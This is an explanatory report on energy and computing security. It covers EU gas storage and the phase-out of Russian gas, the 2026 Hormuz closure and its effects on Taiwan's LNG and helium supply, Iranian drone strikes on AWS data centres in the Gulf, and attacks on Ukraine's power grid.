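Moll and colleagues respond to the timing objection by subtracting the Russian gas Germany imported from April to August 2022, about 100 terawatt-hours, from the roughly 160 it had in storage at the end of the winter. Without those imports, Germany would still have had about 60, a quarter of its storage capacity. This calculation assumes that Germany could have bought just as much gas from other suppliers, although the whole EU would have been bidding for it months earlier. It suggests that a shortage would have been unlikely but gives little indication of the price.

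### What Russia gained and lost

Russia's gas leverage was most effective before Russia cut supplies. According to Moll and colleagues, Germany chose to keep importing Russian gas and, partly for fear of a cut-off, was slow to back Ukraine and to support other sanctions. They call the failure to act sooner a major missed opportunity. After gas stopped flowing through Nord Stream 1, Russia had little left to threaten Germany with. The EU kept its sanctions and continued to arm Ukraine, and Russia turned to bombing Ukraine's power system.

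High prices at first partly made up for Russia's lost gas sales. UNIAN's *ЄС остаточно відмовиться від російського газу* reports that EU buyers have paid Russia about 232 billion euros for gas and other goods since 2022, roughly as much as EU countries have given Ukraine in support. But Russia's share of EU gas imports fell from 45 to 12 per cent, according to European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Gazprom reported a loss for 2023, its first in more than two decades. It cannot easily sell the gas elsewhere, because no pipeline to China connects to the West Siberian fields that supplied Europe.

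Russia can redirect its LNG more easily than its pipeline gas. About 80 per cent of the output of its Arctic plant at Yamal goes to Europe, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Kurz vor Russland-LNG-Verbot*, and the producer, Novatek, plans to send much of it to China once the EU stops buying.

### Storage rules and the end of Russian imports

The empty stores of 2021 led the EU to regulate gas storage. Since 2022 it has required member states to fill their stores before winter, to 90 per cent in a normal year. They can now reach that level at any time between 1 October and 1 December, and may fall up to 10 percentage points short in difficult conditions. Unlike the oil stocks that members of the International Energy Agency hold, most of this gas is meant for use in an ordinary winter, so it offers much less protection against a long cut-off.

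In 2026 the EU missed even the relaxed target. Its gas stores peaked at about 75 per cent full and had fallen to 64.5 per cent by the end of November, the lowest for that date since records began in 2011, according to TASS's *Europe enters winter with record-low gas storage levels* (2026). TASS is a Russian state agency with an interest in the story, but it used European industry data. The stores then held 70.6 billion cubic metres, which would last a little over six months at November's record net withdrawal of 11.2 billion a month. However, midwinter demand is higher, and stores release gas more slowly as they empty.

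The war in the Gulf and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz have made refilling gas storage expensive. Voloshin (2026) reports in *No easy heat* that the gas price passed 100 euros in late October for the first time since 2022.

The EU is phasing out Russian gas during this shortage. TRT Haber's *AB'nin Rus gazından çıkış sürecinde ABD'ye bağımlılık riski büyüyor* sets out the timetable that member states adopted in January 2026. Bans on short-term contracts took effect on 25 April for LNG and on 17 June for pipeline gas. Bans on long-term contracts follow on 1 January 2027 for LNG and on 30 September 2027 for pipeline gas. The EU may delay the last ban to 1 November if its gas storage is too low.

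EU imports of Russian LNG were 9 per cent higher in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier. They fell by 46 per cent in August and then rose by 60 per cent in September, according to figures from the research group CREA cited in Temnycky's *Ρωσικό LNG*. A CREA analyst expects buyers to import as much as they can until the ban takes effect.

TRT Haber relays a Wall Street Journal report that American envoys proposed in September resuming sales of Russian gas to Europe through Ukraine, with an American company as the middleman. The EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, replied that no deal between Washington and Moscow could override EU law. EconoTimes' *EU Says Russian Gas Phase-Out Will Stand Regardless of Ukraine War* (2026) notes that the phase-out law has a limited exception for emergencies.

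The United States supplied 57 per cent of the EU's LNG in 2025 and about 70 per cent between August and October 2026. If it replaces all Russian cargoes next year, its share could reach 75 per cent, an analyst told TRT Haber. Unlike Germany with Nord Stream, LNG buyers can look for another seller, but they have fewer to choose from while Gulf cargoes are scarce. The EU's negotiators have agreed to delay new methane rules for imported gas by two years, after heavy lobbying by the United States and other exporters.

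## The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Qatar produces about a fifth of the world's LNG, and tankers carrying it to Asia or Europe must pass through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman. Iran has restricted shipping there since 28 February 2026. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, had been buying a third of its LNG and most of its helium from Qatar. By the end of July, the closure had made Taiwan's energy much more expensive but had not stopped the production of AI chips.

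### From the first strikes to December

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American commanders had warned President Trump that Iran might close the strait, but he expected Iran to give in first. Within hours of the first strikes, Iran's Revolutionary Guards radioed ships that none could pass.

Tanker traffic through the strait fell almost to zero, although the strait remained legally open and Iran did not have to stop every ship. Iran hit several tankers in the first days of March and later laid mines, and higher costs deterred other shipowners. Insuring a tanker worth 100 million dollars against war risk had cost about 125,000 dollars per crossing. Just before the strikes, the price rose to as much as 400,000 dollars, and by 9 March rates had gone up another four to six times. Insurers also withdrew liability cover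 from 5 March.

A ceasefire on 8 April was supposed to reopen the strait. Talks in Islamabad then failed, and on 13 April the US Navy began blockading Iran's ports. Iran announced on 17 April that merchant ships could pass, but it restored its restrictions a day later because the American blockade continued. By then about 2,000 ships and 20,000 mariners were stuck in the Gulf.

On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war and both blockades. It promised safe passage for 60 days, according to IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Status Today*. Three days later Iran said it had closed the strait again because Israel was still striking Lebanon. Iranian forces hit more ships in early July, the truce collapsed, and the United States resumed its blockade.

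Iran and the United States now run rival systems for crossing the strait. Iran directs ships along a northern route, requires a permit from an agency it created in May, and attacks ships that cross without its permission. The US Navy escorts ships along a southern route near the coasts of Oman and the United Arab Emirates. The Joint Maritime Information Center, which the US Navy oversees, counted 17 tankers struck between 1 and 26 November, according to Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026).

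Counts of the remaining traffic vary widely. The same centre recorded about 32 American-assisted crossings a day in late November, compared with 138 ships a day in 2025. IBTimes Australia, using ship-tracking data, reported an average of seven a day in early December. Much of the difference probably comes from ships that switch off their transponders to avoid attack, so tracking services miss them.

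### What Iran and the United States wanted

The closure began as retaliation, with no demand attached. On 9 March Iran offered safer passage to countries that expelled the American and Israeli ambassadors. From then on the closure met the test for coercion, because Iran had named a condition. On 27 March Iran barred ships travelling to or from the ports of the United States, Israel and their allies. In April it let seven stranded Malaysian ships leave because it regarded Malaysia as friendly.

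The Arab producers had also rewarded friendly governments in 1973, but they could not control where a tanker went after loading, whereas Iran can attack ships in the strait they have to pass through. But the oil that friendly countries' ships carry out also lowers the price that Iran's enemies pay.

Iran's conditions for reopening the strait changed as the war went on. In April it cited the American blockade, and in June Israel's strikes on Lebanon. On 10 November it said it would not reopen the strait until the United States met its conditions. The speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, has gone further. According to the Arabic news site Elbadil (2026), he said that navigation will never return to what it was before the war and that only the laws of the two coastal states apply in the strait. That is a claim to permanent control, which no American concession on the war would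 settle.

The American blockade was also coercion. Trump had already threatened to destroy Iran's infrastructure if it did not reopen the strait. Without a blockade, Iran could have sold its own oil at crisis prices while keeping its neighbours' oil off the market. Iran had prepared for some loss of sales by exporting at three times its normal rate in mid-February.

Neither side had forced the other to yield by early December. Iran's clearest gain came after the June memorandum, when Washington lifted sanctions on Iranian oil exports, but Washington reimposed them in July. Much of the cost fell on countries that were not fighting. The Jakarta Post's *Middle East LNG industry remains hostage of Iran war* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund expects Qatar's economy to shrink by 8.6 per cent in 2026. Before the war, the IMF had forecast 6.1 per cent growth.

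### Why oil recovered faster than LNG

Oil shipments through the strait fell from 21.6 million barrels a day in the last quarter of 2025 to 4.9 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Global Energy Security Data* (2026). Shipments of liquefied natural gas fell by a larger proportion, from 10.5 billion to 0.8 billion cubic feet a day. The agency warns that these figures are uncertain because ships' transponder signals from the strait have become especially unreliable.

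Oil shipments through the strait then partly recovered. Yicai's *美国称霍尔木兹海峡石油运输量第三季度增长78%* (2026) reports an EIA estimate of 9.1 million barrels a day for the third quarter. The tracking firm Kpler put September at 16 million, about 80 per cent of the pre-war level. Both figures can be right only if July and August averaged less than 6 million.

Exporters had several ways to move oil. Saudi Arabia pumped some through its East-West Pipeline to the Red Sea. Smaller tankers, which Iran attacked less often than the giant ones, carried 2 million barrels a day through the strait in October. Many of these smaller tankers transferred their cargo to other ships off Oman. Governments also released emergency oil stocks.

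Oil was still expensive despite these alternatives, because attacks had made tankers scarce and raised freight rates. Brent crude averaged 124 dollars a barrel in October, according to EIA figures in PortNews' *US energy agency sees Brent at $77 by late 2027* (2026). The price fell below 100 dollars on 4 November.

Qatar has no pipeline that could take its gas exports around the strait, and only specialised tankers can carry LNG. The EIA cites Kpler data showing that no loaded LNG tanker crossed the strait between 1 March and 24 April. Unable to ship its LNG, Qatar shut much of Ras Laffan, the coastal complex where it liquefies its gas.

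Iranian missiles then wrecked two of the plant's production lines, or trains, in March. The trains had supplied about 17 per cent of Qatar's LNG exports. QatarEnergy, the state gas company, estimated the lost revenue at 20 billion dollars a year and expected repairs to take three to five years. *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the company now aims to restart the trains by mid-2029. Even after a peace agreement, restoring that capacity would take longer than reopening the strait.

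Qatar's LNG exports have partly recovered. Tankers loaded 35 cargoes in October, up from 21 in September, although The Jakarta Post had expected exports to collapse that month as attacks increased. The National's *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began* (2026) gives a projection of 3.3 million tonnes for November, about half the pre-war volume. Only about 15 per cent of the month's cargoes left on ships with their transponders switched on, and those were bound for Kuwait, inside the Gulf.

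American exporters filled part of the gap. Their LNG sales are on course to rise about 14 per cent this year to 123 million tonnes. The extra 15 million tonnes equals a little over two months of Qatar's normal exports, so buyers in Asia and Europe still had to compete for a smaller supply. By late September, prices in both regions had nearly tripled from their pre-war level.

### Taiwan's 11 days of gas

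Taiwan imports 97 per cent of its energy. Gas generates about half of its electricity, and in February its gas stocks would have lasted 11 days and its oil stocks five months, according to Sanlih News's *封鎖啟示錄* (2026), which uses government figures. Gas stocks are small because Taiwan's import terminals have too little capacity, and local opposition has slowed their expansion.

Taiwan's factories would have lost power after 11 days only if all its gas imports had stopped. Qatar supplied 33.7 per cent of Taiwan's LNG in 2025, according to Infobae's *Taiwán asegura que su suministro de gas natural está "garantizado" hasta septiembre* (2026). Australia supplied almost as much, and its tankers do not go near the Gulf.

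Measured in days of normal use, S in the buffer formula is 11, U is 1 and R is 0.663. The daily shortfall is therefore 0.337, and

T = 11 / 0.337 ≈ 33 days

If Taiwan had also cut its gas use by a tenth, the stock would have lasted about 46 days. Burning more coal has the same effect in the formula as saving gas.

Taiwan also had some warning, because tankers take about two weeks to sail there from Qatar and cargoes that had left before the war kept arriving until about the middle of March. Stocks lasting 33 days from then would have run out around 17 April. In practice, trouble would have come sooner, because operators cannot empty their tanks completely and one delayed ship could leave a terminal short.

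Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, told lawmakers on 3 March that the gas shipments for early March had already cleared the strait and that the government had secured gas from elsewhere for the rest of the month. *Gas supply secure through March, minister says amid rationing fears* (Liu and Lee, 2026) describes his ministry's plan for a long closure. CPC, the state oil and gas company, would first redirect cargoes from countries such as Australia and the United States, then arrange swaps with Japanese and South Korean buyers, and finally buy gas on the open market. Kung called restarting coal-fired power stations a last resort.

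On 8 May the ministry said that Taiwan had had no shortage of electricity or oil since the war began, and that it had secured gas supplies until September. The ministry wanted to prevent panic, so its account may not be neutral, but it would have struggled to hide blackouts. No loaded LNG tanker had come through the strait by 24 April, a week after stocks would have run out by the calculation above. Other suppliers must therefore have delivered a lot of gas by then, and Taiwan may also have switched partly to other fuels.

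CPC hoped to receive Qatari gas again from early September if the strait reopened (Liu, 2026, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*). The strait did not fully reopen, and QatarEnergy kept deliveries to major Asian and European buyers suspended into the winter (The National, 2026, *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply*). Taiwan had already brought forward its winter fuel planning in July, when the fighting spread to the Red Sea. *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (Chuang, 2026) described domestic supply as stable at the time.

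Long-term contracts explain little of this. Two weeks before the war, CPC had agreed to buy up to 1.2 million tonnes of LNG a year from the American exporter Cheniere, but deliveries were not due to begin until June or to reach that level until 2027. Even the full contract would replace only about a sixth of what Qatar had supplied to Taiwan, which imports more than 20 million tonnes a year.

Taiwan could afford to outbid other importers, as Germany had in 2022. Its government proposed a record supplementary budget of 19.8 billion US dollars, nearly 70 per cent of it for energy subsidies and investment, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget*. Pakistan, which also relied on Qatar, plans to buy ten LNG cargoes for the winter at about twice its Qatari contract price, according to UA.News' *QatarEnergy extends LNG force majeure through 2026* (2026).

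None of this protects Taiwan from a blockade of its own ports. If China stopped all tankers, R would be zero and the stocks would last 11 days at normal use. Suppliers in Australia and the United States could not deliver, however much Taiwan paid.

### Helium from the same plant

Qatar supplies about a third of the world's helium. It separates the helium out when it processes natural gas, so its helium output depends on how much gas it processes, however high the price of helium goes. Qatar stopped production in March after the Iranian strikes, according to CBS News' *It's not just oil*.

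Chip factories use helium mainly to control heat. To etch circuit patterns into a silicon wafer, a machine bombards the wafer with a hot, electrically charged gas inside a near-vacuum. Heat escapes poorly through a vacuum, so the machine feeds a thin layer of helium between the wafer and its holder. Helium conducts heat much better than most gases and does not react with the silicon. Uneven temperatures across the wafer would make the machine etch some circuits too deeply and others not deeply enough. Factories also use helium to find leaks in their vacuum chambers.

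Taiwan's chipmakers were more exposed than any other major buyer. They got nearly 88 per cent of their rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). Rare gases include neon and argon as well as helium, so helium's own share may differ somewhat. Taiwan became much more vulnerable over this period without anyone coercing it into buying from Qatar.

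Helium is also harder to stockpile than oil. Suppliers ship it as a liquid at about −269 °C, and it slowly boils off even in insulated tanks. Stocks and containers already at sea could cover the first weeks of a cut-off, and factories can capture and purify some of the helium they use. In a longer interruption, they need helium from another producer.

That producer was mainly the United States. On 31 July, Wang (2026) reported in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had so far avoided broad production disruptions related to helium. A cut that began in March would probably have reached the factories by then. On the same day, Yu (2026) warned in *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US* that advanced chipmaking was still at risk. Both accounts can be true because the factories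 kept running by depending more heavily on one new supplier.

The closure did not disrupt electricity or helium supplies enough to stop chip production in its first five months. Its effect on chip prices is harder to isolate. More expensive power and helium raise a factory's costs, but fast-growing demand for AI chips would have pushed prices up even without a war.

### Data centres that burn domestic gas

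A data centre's exposure to the closure depends on whether exporters can ship more gas out of its home market. If they can, foreign buyers bid up the domestic price. If the export terminals are already full, a shortage overseas has little effect on domestic customers.

American LNG terminals were close to their export capacity. By late April the Asian LNG price had risen 51 per cent since the war began, to 16.02 dollars per million British thermal units, while the American natural gas price had fallen 9 per cent. The EIA attributed the fall to ample domestic supplies and the limited scope for raising exports quickly. Its April *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecast that the American price would average 3.67 dollars in 2026, up from 3.53 in 2025. At least in its first months, the closure had little effect on fuel prices for American data centres running on domestic gas.

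A modern gas plant needs roughly 7 million British thermal units to produce a megawatt-hour of electricity, so the fuel costs about 26 dollars at 3.67 dollars per million units and 112 dollars at the Asian price. A data centre that burns gas for its power and draws 100 megawatts uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. Its fuel would cost about 62,000 dollars a day at the lower price and 269,000 at the Asian price, a gap of some 76 million dollars a year.

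Higher gas prices would hurt a large gas-powered AI data center, but the site costs billions of dollars to build and fill with chips, and its owner would lose more by leaving them idle. The operator will usually pay for the gas as long as someone can deliver it.

American operators may be less insulated next time. The EIA expects American LNG exports to rise from 15 billion cubic feet a day in 2025 to 19 billion in 2027. As companies build more export terminals, foreign buyers can bid for more American gas, so a shortage in Asia will affect American prices more.

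Operators in Europe and East Asia have no such protection, because imported LNG largely sets the price of their gas. Europe's benchmark price reached 97.53 euros per megawatt-hour on 28 October. At that price, a power plant that turns half the energy in its gas into electricity would spend about 195 euros on fuel for each megawatt-hour it generated.

A site with cheap local gas can still depend on the Gulf for the diesel in its backup generators. Diesel cost 180 dollars a barrel in October, about 77 per cent more than before the war, according to TV3's *Naftos rinkoje*. Iran had attacked refineries in neighbouring countries, and Ukraine had attacked Russian ones. Running the generators for a few hours would still cost little, but in a long blackout the operator would need repeated deliveries in a tight market.

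Data centres in the Gulf states are the least exposed to an export blockade, since gas that can't leave the region is available to local power stations. But they are within range of Iranian weapons, and Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres there.

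## Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf

On 1 and 2 March 2026, the second and third days of the war, Iranian drones put three Amazon data centres in the Gulf out of action. Reuters called the first strike the earliest known case of military action disrupting a data centre run by a major American technology company, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. Iran's weapons could reach the sites, although it had no legal authority over them and controlled nothing they depended on. By September Amazon had given up on recovering some of its customers' data.

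### What Amazon reported

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), groups its data centres into regions. The UAE and Bahrain each host one region with three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections.

AWS (2026) reported on its public status page that "objects" had struck a data centre in one of the UAE zones at about 4.30 pm local time on 1 March and started a fire. Firefighters cut the building's power, including its generators. About 17 hours later, on the morning of 2 March, a second UAE zone and one of the Bahrain zones lost power within minutes of each other. Many news reports date all three losses to 1 March because the status page uses Pacific time, in which it was still that evening.

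For a day and a half, AWS reported only "localized" power problems. It then confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the UAE and that another had struck close to a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

### Why the remaining zone could not cope

If a local failure, such as a burnt-out transformer, shuts down one zone, the other two take over its work. AWS designed its main storage service, S3, to survive the complete loss of one zone, and S3 ran normally after the first UAE zone lost power. When the second zone failed, customers could no longer reliably store or retrieve files.

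Part of the difficulty is keeping copies of data consistent. Many systems keep a copy in each of three zones and accept a change only after two zones have recorded it. If one zone fails, the system can still check the two remaining copies against each other, but if two fail, it cannot confirm that the last copy is up to date, so it stops accepting changes.

Spare capacity can also run out if two of a region's three zones fail. Suppose each zone can do 100 units of work and normally does 66. If one fails, the other two can cover its share by doing 99 units each. If two fail, the last zone can do only about half of the 198 units needed. In the UAE, machines already running in the third zone kept running, but customers could not start new ones anywhere in the region.

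The case for zones depends on them failing independently. If each zone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that at least two of the three fail on the same day is about 3 in a million. In a war the failures are related, because an attacker with a reason to strike one zone has the same reason to strike the others. If the daily chance of an attack that disables two zones is 1 in 1,000, the region is more than 300 times as likely to fail as it would be if failures were unrelated. Building zones some distance apart helps against floods and fires, but much less against an attacker who can reach the whole country.

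Amazon advised customers to move to regions in the United States, Europe or Asia. But the loss of the second zone had also disrupted the web console and command-line tools that customers use to manage their machines. The console did not work properly again until 3 March.

### What customers lost

Three large banks in the UAE (Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank) and the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan reported serious outages, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Careem, an app that millions of people in the UAE use to order taxis and food, also went down. There was no stored computing capacity to fall back on, so the disruption took effect immediately. Companies with a working copy of their systems in another region could switch to it, while the rest had to rebuild from backups.

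Data residency rules, which require certain records to stay in the country, made this harder. Amazon had only one region in the UAE, so a bank that kept its records with Amazon there had nowhere else to put them. The UAE has since allowed data to go abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), a reprint from the Wall Street Journal.

The more than 100 services that AWS lists as disrupted in the UAE include its two main AI services. Bedrock gives customers access to ready-made models, and SageMaker lets them build their own. Access to a ready-made model is probably easier to replace than a bank's records, because the same model can run in a data centre in Europe. A model that a customer had trained and stored only in the UAE was as exposed as any other file stored only there.

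Amazon's repair estimates kept growing. On 1 March it expected repairs to take several hours, and by the next day at least a day. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March, and in April a second zone there failed, which took the whole region offline. On 30 April Amazon said restoring either region would take several months, and it suspended billing in both.

Some customers had never dealt with Amazon directly. MongoDB, which sells hosted databases that run on other companies' clouds, told its users in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain and that even the backups there were inaccessible.

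According to Markovic (2026), *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, Amazon confirmed on 15 September that data stored only in its Bahrain region, or only in the first UAE zone that Iran hit, was permanently lost. Data that Amazon had spread across zones in the UAE may still be recoverable. In Bahrain, the damage was too extensive even for services designed to survive the loss of a zone.

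Amazon says most customers had moved out in time, but its notices do not give the number who had not. Customers in Bahrain had about a month between the loss of the first zone and the loss of the second. The surviving zones gave customers time to copy their data elsewhere, but only those who did so benefited.

Amazon says it is replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE and will give an update on Bahrain in early 2027. In mid-November AWS still listed both regions as disrupted. In its September notice, AWS also listed the third UAE zone as affected, though that zone had been working normally in March, and did not explain why.

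### The cables to the replacement

A company in Dubai that moves its systems to Europe needs an undersea cable to reach them. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes at least 50 milliseconds to travel 5,000 kilometres and back. That delay can matter for financial trading, but someone waiting several seconds for an AI model's answer would not notice it.

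Many of the internet cables between Asia and Europe run under the Red Sea and through the Bab al-Mandab Strait, off Yemen. Damage to four of them in 2024 disrupted about a quarter of the traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East, according to *If Compute is the New Oil*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS shortly before the war. Yemen's Houthi movement, an ally of Iran, denied cutting them. Dragged anchors can also break cables, as one did near Egypt in 2008, so the cause of a break may be hard to establish.

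Network operators can send traffic over other cables, as oil companies redirected tankers in 1973, but those cables have limited spare capacity and the longer routes add delay. If only the cables broke, a Gulf data centre would still serve local users. A break would do more damage after a strike on the data centre, when those users depend on machines in Europe. The fighting spread to the Red Sea in July 2026, so the same war now threatens both the Gulf's data centres and a main cable route to the European machines that would replace them.

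### Iran's reasons and its threats

Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site because such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. The American military runs some of its computing on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence functions, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). Amazon declined to comment on Iran's claim, and it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected any military computing.

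Amazon would probably not discuss a military customer's systems in wartime, so its silence is weak evidence either way. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said the United States keeps its sensitive government workloads on American soil, though the strikes may have affected contractors' data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. If he is right, the strikes did little to disrupt the American military's computing. Iran's stated reason for the strikes also concerned Bahrain, where the drone landed near the site, not the two sites in the UAE that its drones hit directly.

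The March strikes therefore look like retaliation combined with an attempt at denial. Iran attached no demand to them in the statements reported by Fortune and Tom's Hardware, but within weeks it did make one. On 31 March the Revolutionary Guards named 18 American technology companies as military targets, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and Apple, according to the news site Parameter. Soon afterwards they announced another attack on Amazon in Bahrain. They said they had warned that they would target such companies "if the assassinations continue", and threatened to punish the listed companies much more severely if there were more assassinations (Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*).

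That statement set a condition, so it was coercion, of the kind Fishman calls compellence. But Amazon could not end the killings. Iran was hurting companies so that they, or the damage done to them, would put pressure on the American and Israeli governments, much as the Arab producers had pushed Europe and Japan to put pressure on Israel. A ceasefire followed on 8 April, but the threat to data centres probably contributed little to it compared with the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which did far more harm to the United States and its allies.

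The Guards also claimed, without offering evidence, that Amazon was preparing to leave the region. Amazon has since said it remains committed to both countries.

In July the Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain in response to an American attack on Iran's Darkhovin nuclear site, according to the trade publication Capacity. They had already claimed in the spring to have destroyed an Amazon data centre there. Amazon's status page did not confirm the July strike (w.media, *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*, 2026). The strike seems to have had no effect on Amazon's services, because customers had moved away long before (Morales, *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*).

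Once Amazon's Bahrain region was offline and its customers had left, Iran had little more to threaten there. Gazprom had the same problem after it shut Nord Stream 1. Iran's remaining leverage is over sites that strikes could still disrupt. The Guards have directly threatened Stargate UAE, a data-centre project for OpenAI that Morales values at 30 billion dollars.

### What changed for investors

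A company that has not yet committed to a site can respond to such a threat by waiting. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI had still not signed its lease in the UAE as of mid-September. The war is an obvious possible reason for the delay, but price, power or the supply of chips, which need American export licences, can also hold up a lease this large.

Before the war, Microsoft was investing 15 billion dollars in the UAE, according to Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026). Amazon planned to spend 5.3 billion dollars on a new region in Saudi Arabia, which it had expected to launch in 2026. Amazon's share price fell sharply on the morning after the first strikes but recovered within days (Halverson, in *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech’s exposure*). Shareholders evidently did not think that losing two small regions would do Amazon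 much harm. Their reaction is weak evidence of how much harm an owner would suffer from losing a campus where it had concentrated billions of dollars' worth of AI chips.

In the Carnegie Endowment paper *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimated how the war could affect returns on a data centre in the Gulf. They modelled an AI data centre drawing 100 megawatts in each of ten countries, including building and equipment costs, running costs, taxes and revenue over 12 years. Without the war, returns were highest in the UAE, about 3.5 per cent above those in the United States, largely because developers there can get a site running in about 22 months, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany.

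They then added two versions of the war:

| | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in costs other than computing equipment | 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Annual war insurance, as a share of capital cost | 0.5 per cent | 1 per cent |
| UAE returns compared with the United States | 1.7 per cent lower | 7.8 per cent lower |

In the prolonged war the UAE drops from first place to sixth. The delay probably explains about half of the fall in each case. In the same model, a year's delay costs an American site about 550 million dollars, or 5.5 per cent of its value, because the site loses its early revenue.

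Insurance matters more than higher construction costs. Computing equipment makes up about 80 per cent of the capital cost, so a 20 per cent rise in everything else adds only about 4 per cent to the total. A premium of 1 per cent a year adds 12 per cent over 12 years, before discounting future payments.

The assumed premiums may be too low. Many ordinary commercial policies do not cover war damage, so an owner needs separate cover. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, from roughly a quarter of one per cent of the sum insured to 5 per cent. If that is a yearly price, a budget of 1 per cent of the capital cost would insure only a fifth of the site. The owner would carry the risk on the rest, which the scenarios do not include as a cost. Insurers have also reduced the amount of cover they offer.

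The paper, published in June during the ceasefire, describes its scenarios as highly uncertain. Fighting resumed in July, and Iran was still attacking ships in late November, so the prolonged scenario now looks closer to what has happened. Demand could offset some of the loss. In the model, a 5 per cent rise in revenue lifts a site's value by about 8.5 per cent, so customers willing to pay about 5 per cent more for computing in the Gulf than in the United States could close even the larger gap. After the March strikes, however, some customers may want a discount.

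According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, the UAE has considered putting data centres underground and defending them against drones. Stronger buildings would be affordable because computing equipment makes up most of a data centre's cost. If they raised all other costs by half, the total would rise by about 10 per cent. But a design that took an extra year to build would lose a year of early revenue, and by the Carnegie figures that loss would be greater than the cost of doubling the site's electricity price.

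## Ukraine's power grid under attack, and what data centres need from a grid

Iran shut down Amazon's data centres in the Gulf with strikes on or beside the buildings. An attacker can also stop a data centre by cutting off its electricity, and Ukraine's grid has been attacked more heavily than any other in recent times. Hackers blacked out parts of the country for a few hours in 2015. Russian missiles and drones have hit power stations and substations since October 2022, and in early December 2026 most regions again had power cuts.

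### The cyberattack of December 2015

On 23 December 2015 hackers attacked three regional electricity companies within half an hour of one another, probably using access they had gained well beforehand. They cut the power at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours, according to CyOTE (2025), an American industrial control system security programme. CFR's *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* (2015) puts the longest outages at six hours.

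The attack left the lines and transformers intact, so staff could drive to the substations and switch the power back on by hand. The companies' control systems took longer to recover. Two months later, all three companies were still operating under constraints, according to the US agency CISA's alert *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*.

The hackers made no demand. The United States attributes the attack to the Russian state. Britain blames Russian military intelligence for it and for a second attack that cut power to a fifth of Kyiv for an hour in December 2016 (Computing's *UK blames Russia's GRU for cyber attacks targeting Georgia*).

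### Four years of missiles and drones

Russia launched its first mass strike on the grid on 10 October 2022, with 84 cruise missiles and 24 drones. UNN's *Four Years of Energy Warfare* reports that Russia concentrated on the transmission network in late 2022, turned to power stations in spring 2024, and later added gas facilities and the plants that heat whole city districts. By October 2026 it was also attacking high-voltage lines directly, according to a representative of the grid operator, Ukrenergo.

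Before the invasion Ukraine had about 38 gigawatts (GW) of dispatchable capacity, meaning power stations that operators can turn up on demand. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. By the IEA's count, Ukraine had 19 GW left after the first year of war and 12 GW after the strikes of spring 2024. The lost capacity includes 6 GW at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian troops occupy but have not destroyed.

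Ukraine rebuilt some capacity in 2025 and lost much of it the following winter. At the worst point, its conventional power stations could supply only 10.5 to 12 GW against peak demand of about 18 GW, according to a Green Deal Ukraine study summarised in UA.NEWS's *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*. Imports, renewables and small generators could fill only part of that gap, so power cuts had to cover the rest.

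Ukraine lost 9 GW of generating capacity that winter, Energy Minister Denys Shmyhal said in September 2026 (*Russia has damaged 1,613 Ukrainian energy facilities*). The government had planned to restore 6.2 GW of it before the next heating season, according to Delo.ua's *Україна має відновити 6,2 ГВт пошкодженої генерації до початку опалювального сезону*. Ekonomichna Pravda reported that crews had repaired 4.8 GW by August, a little over half of the loss.

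That was enough in mild weather. In September Ukraine sold six times as much electricity abroad as it bought. Yet on 9 October Ukrenergo reported that Russian strikes had caused new outages in Kyiv and seven regions. According to UNN, a country can generate enough electricity and still be unable to deliver it, because damaged substations cut off whole areas.

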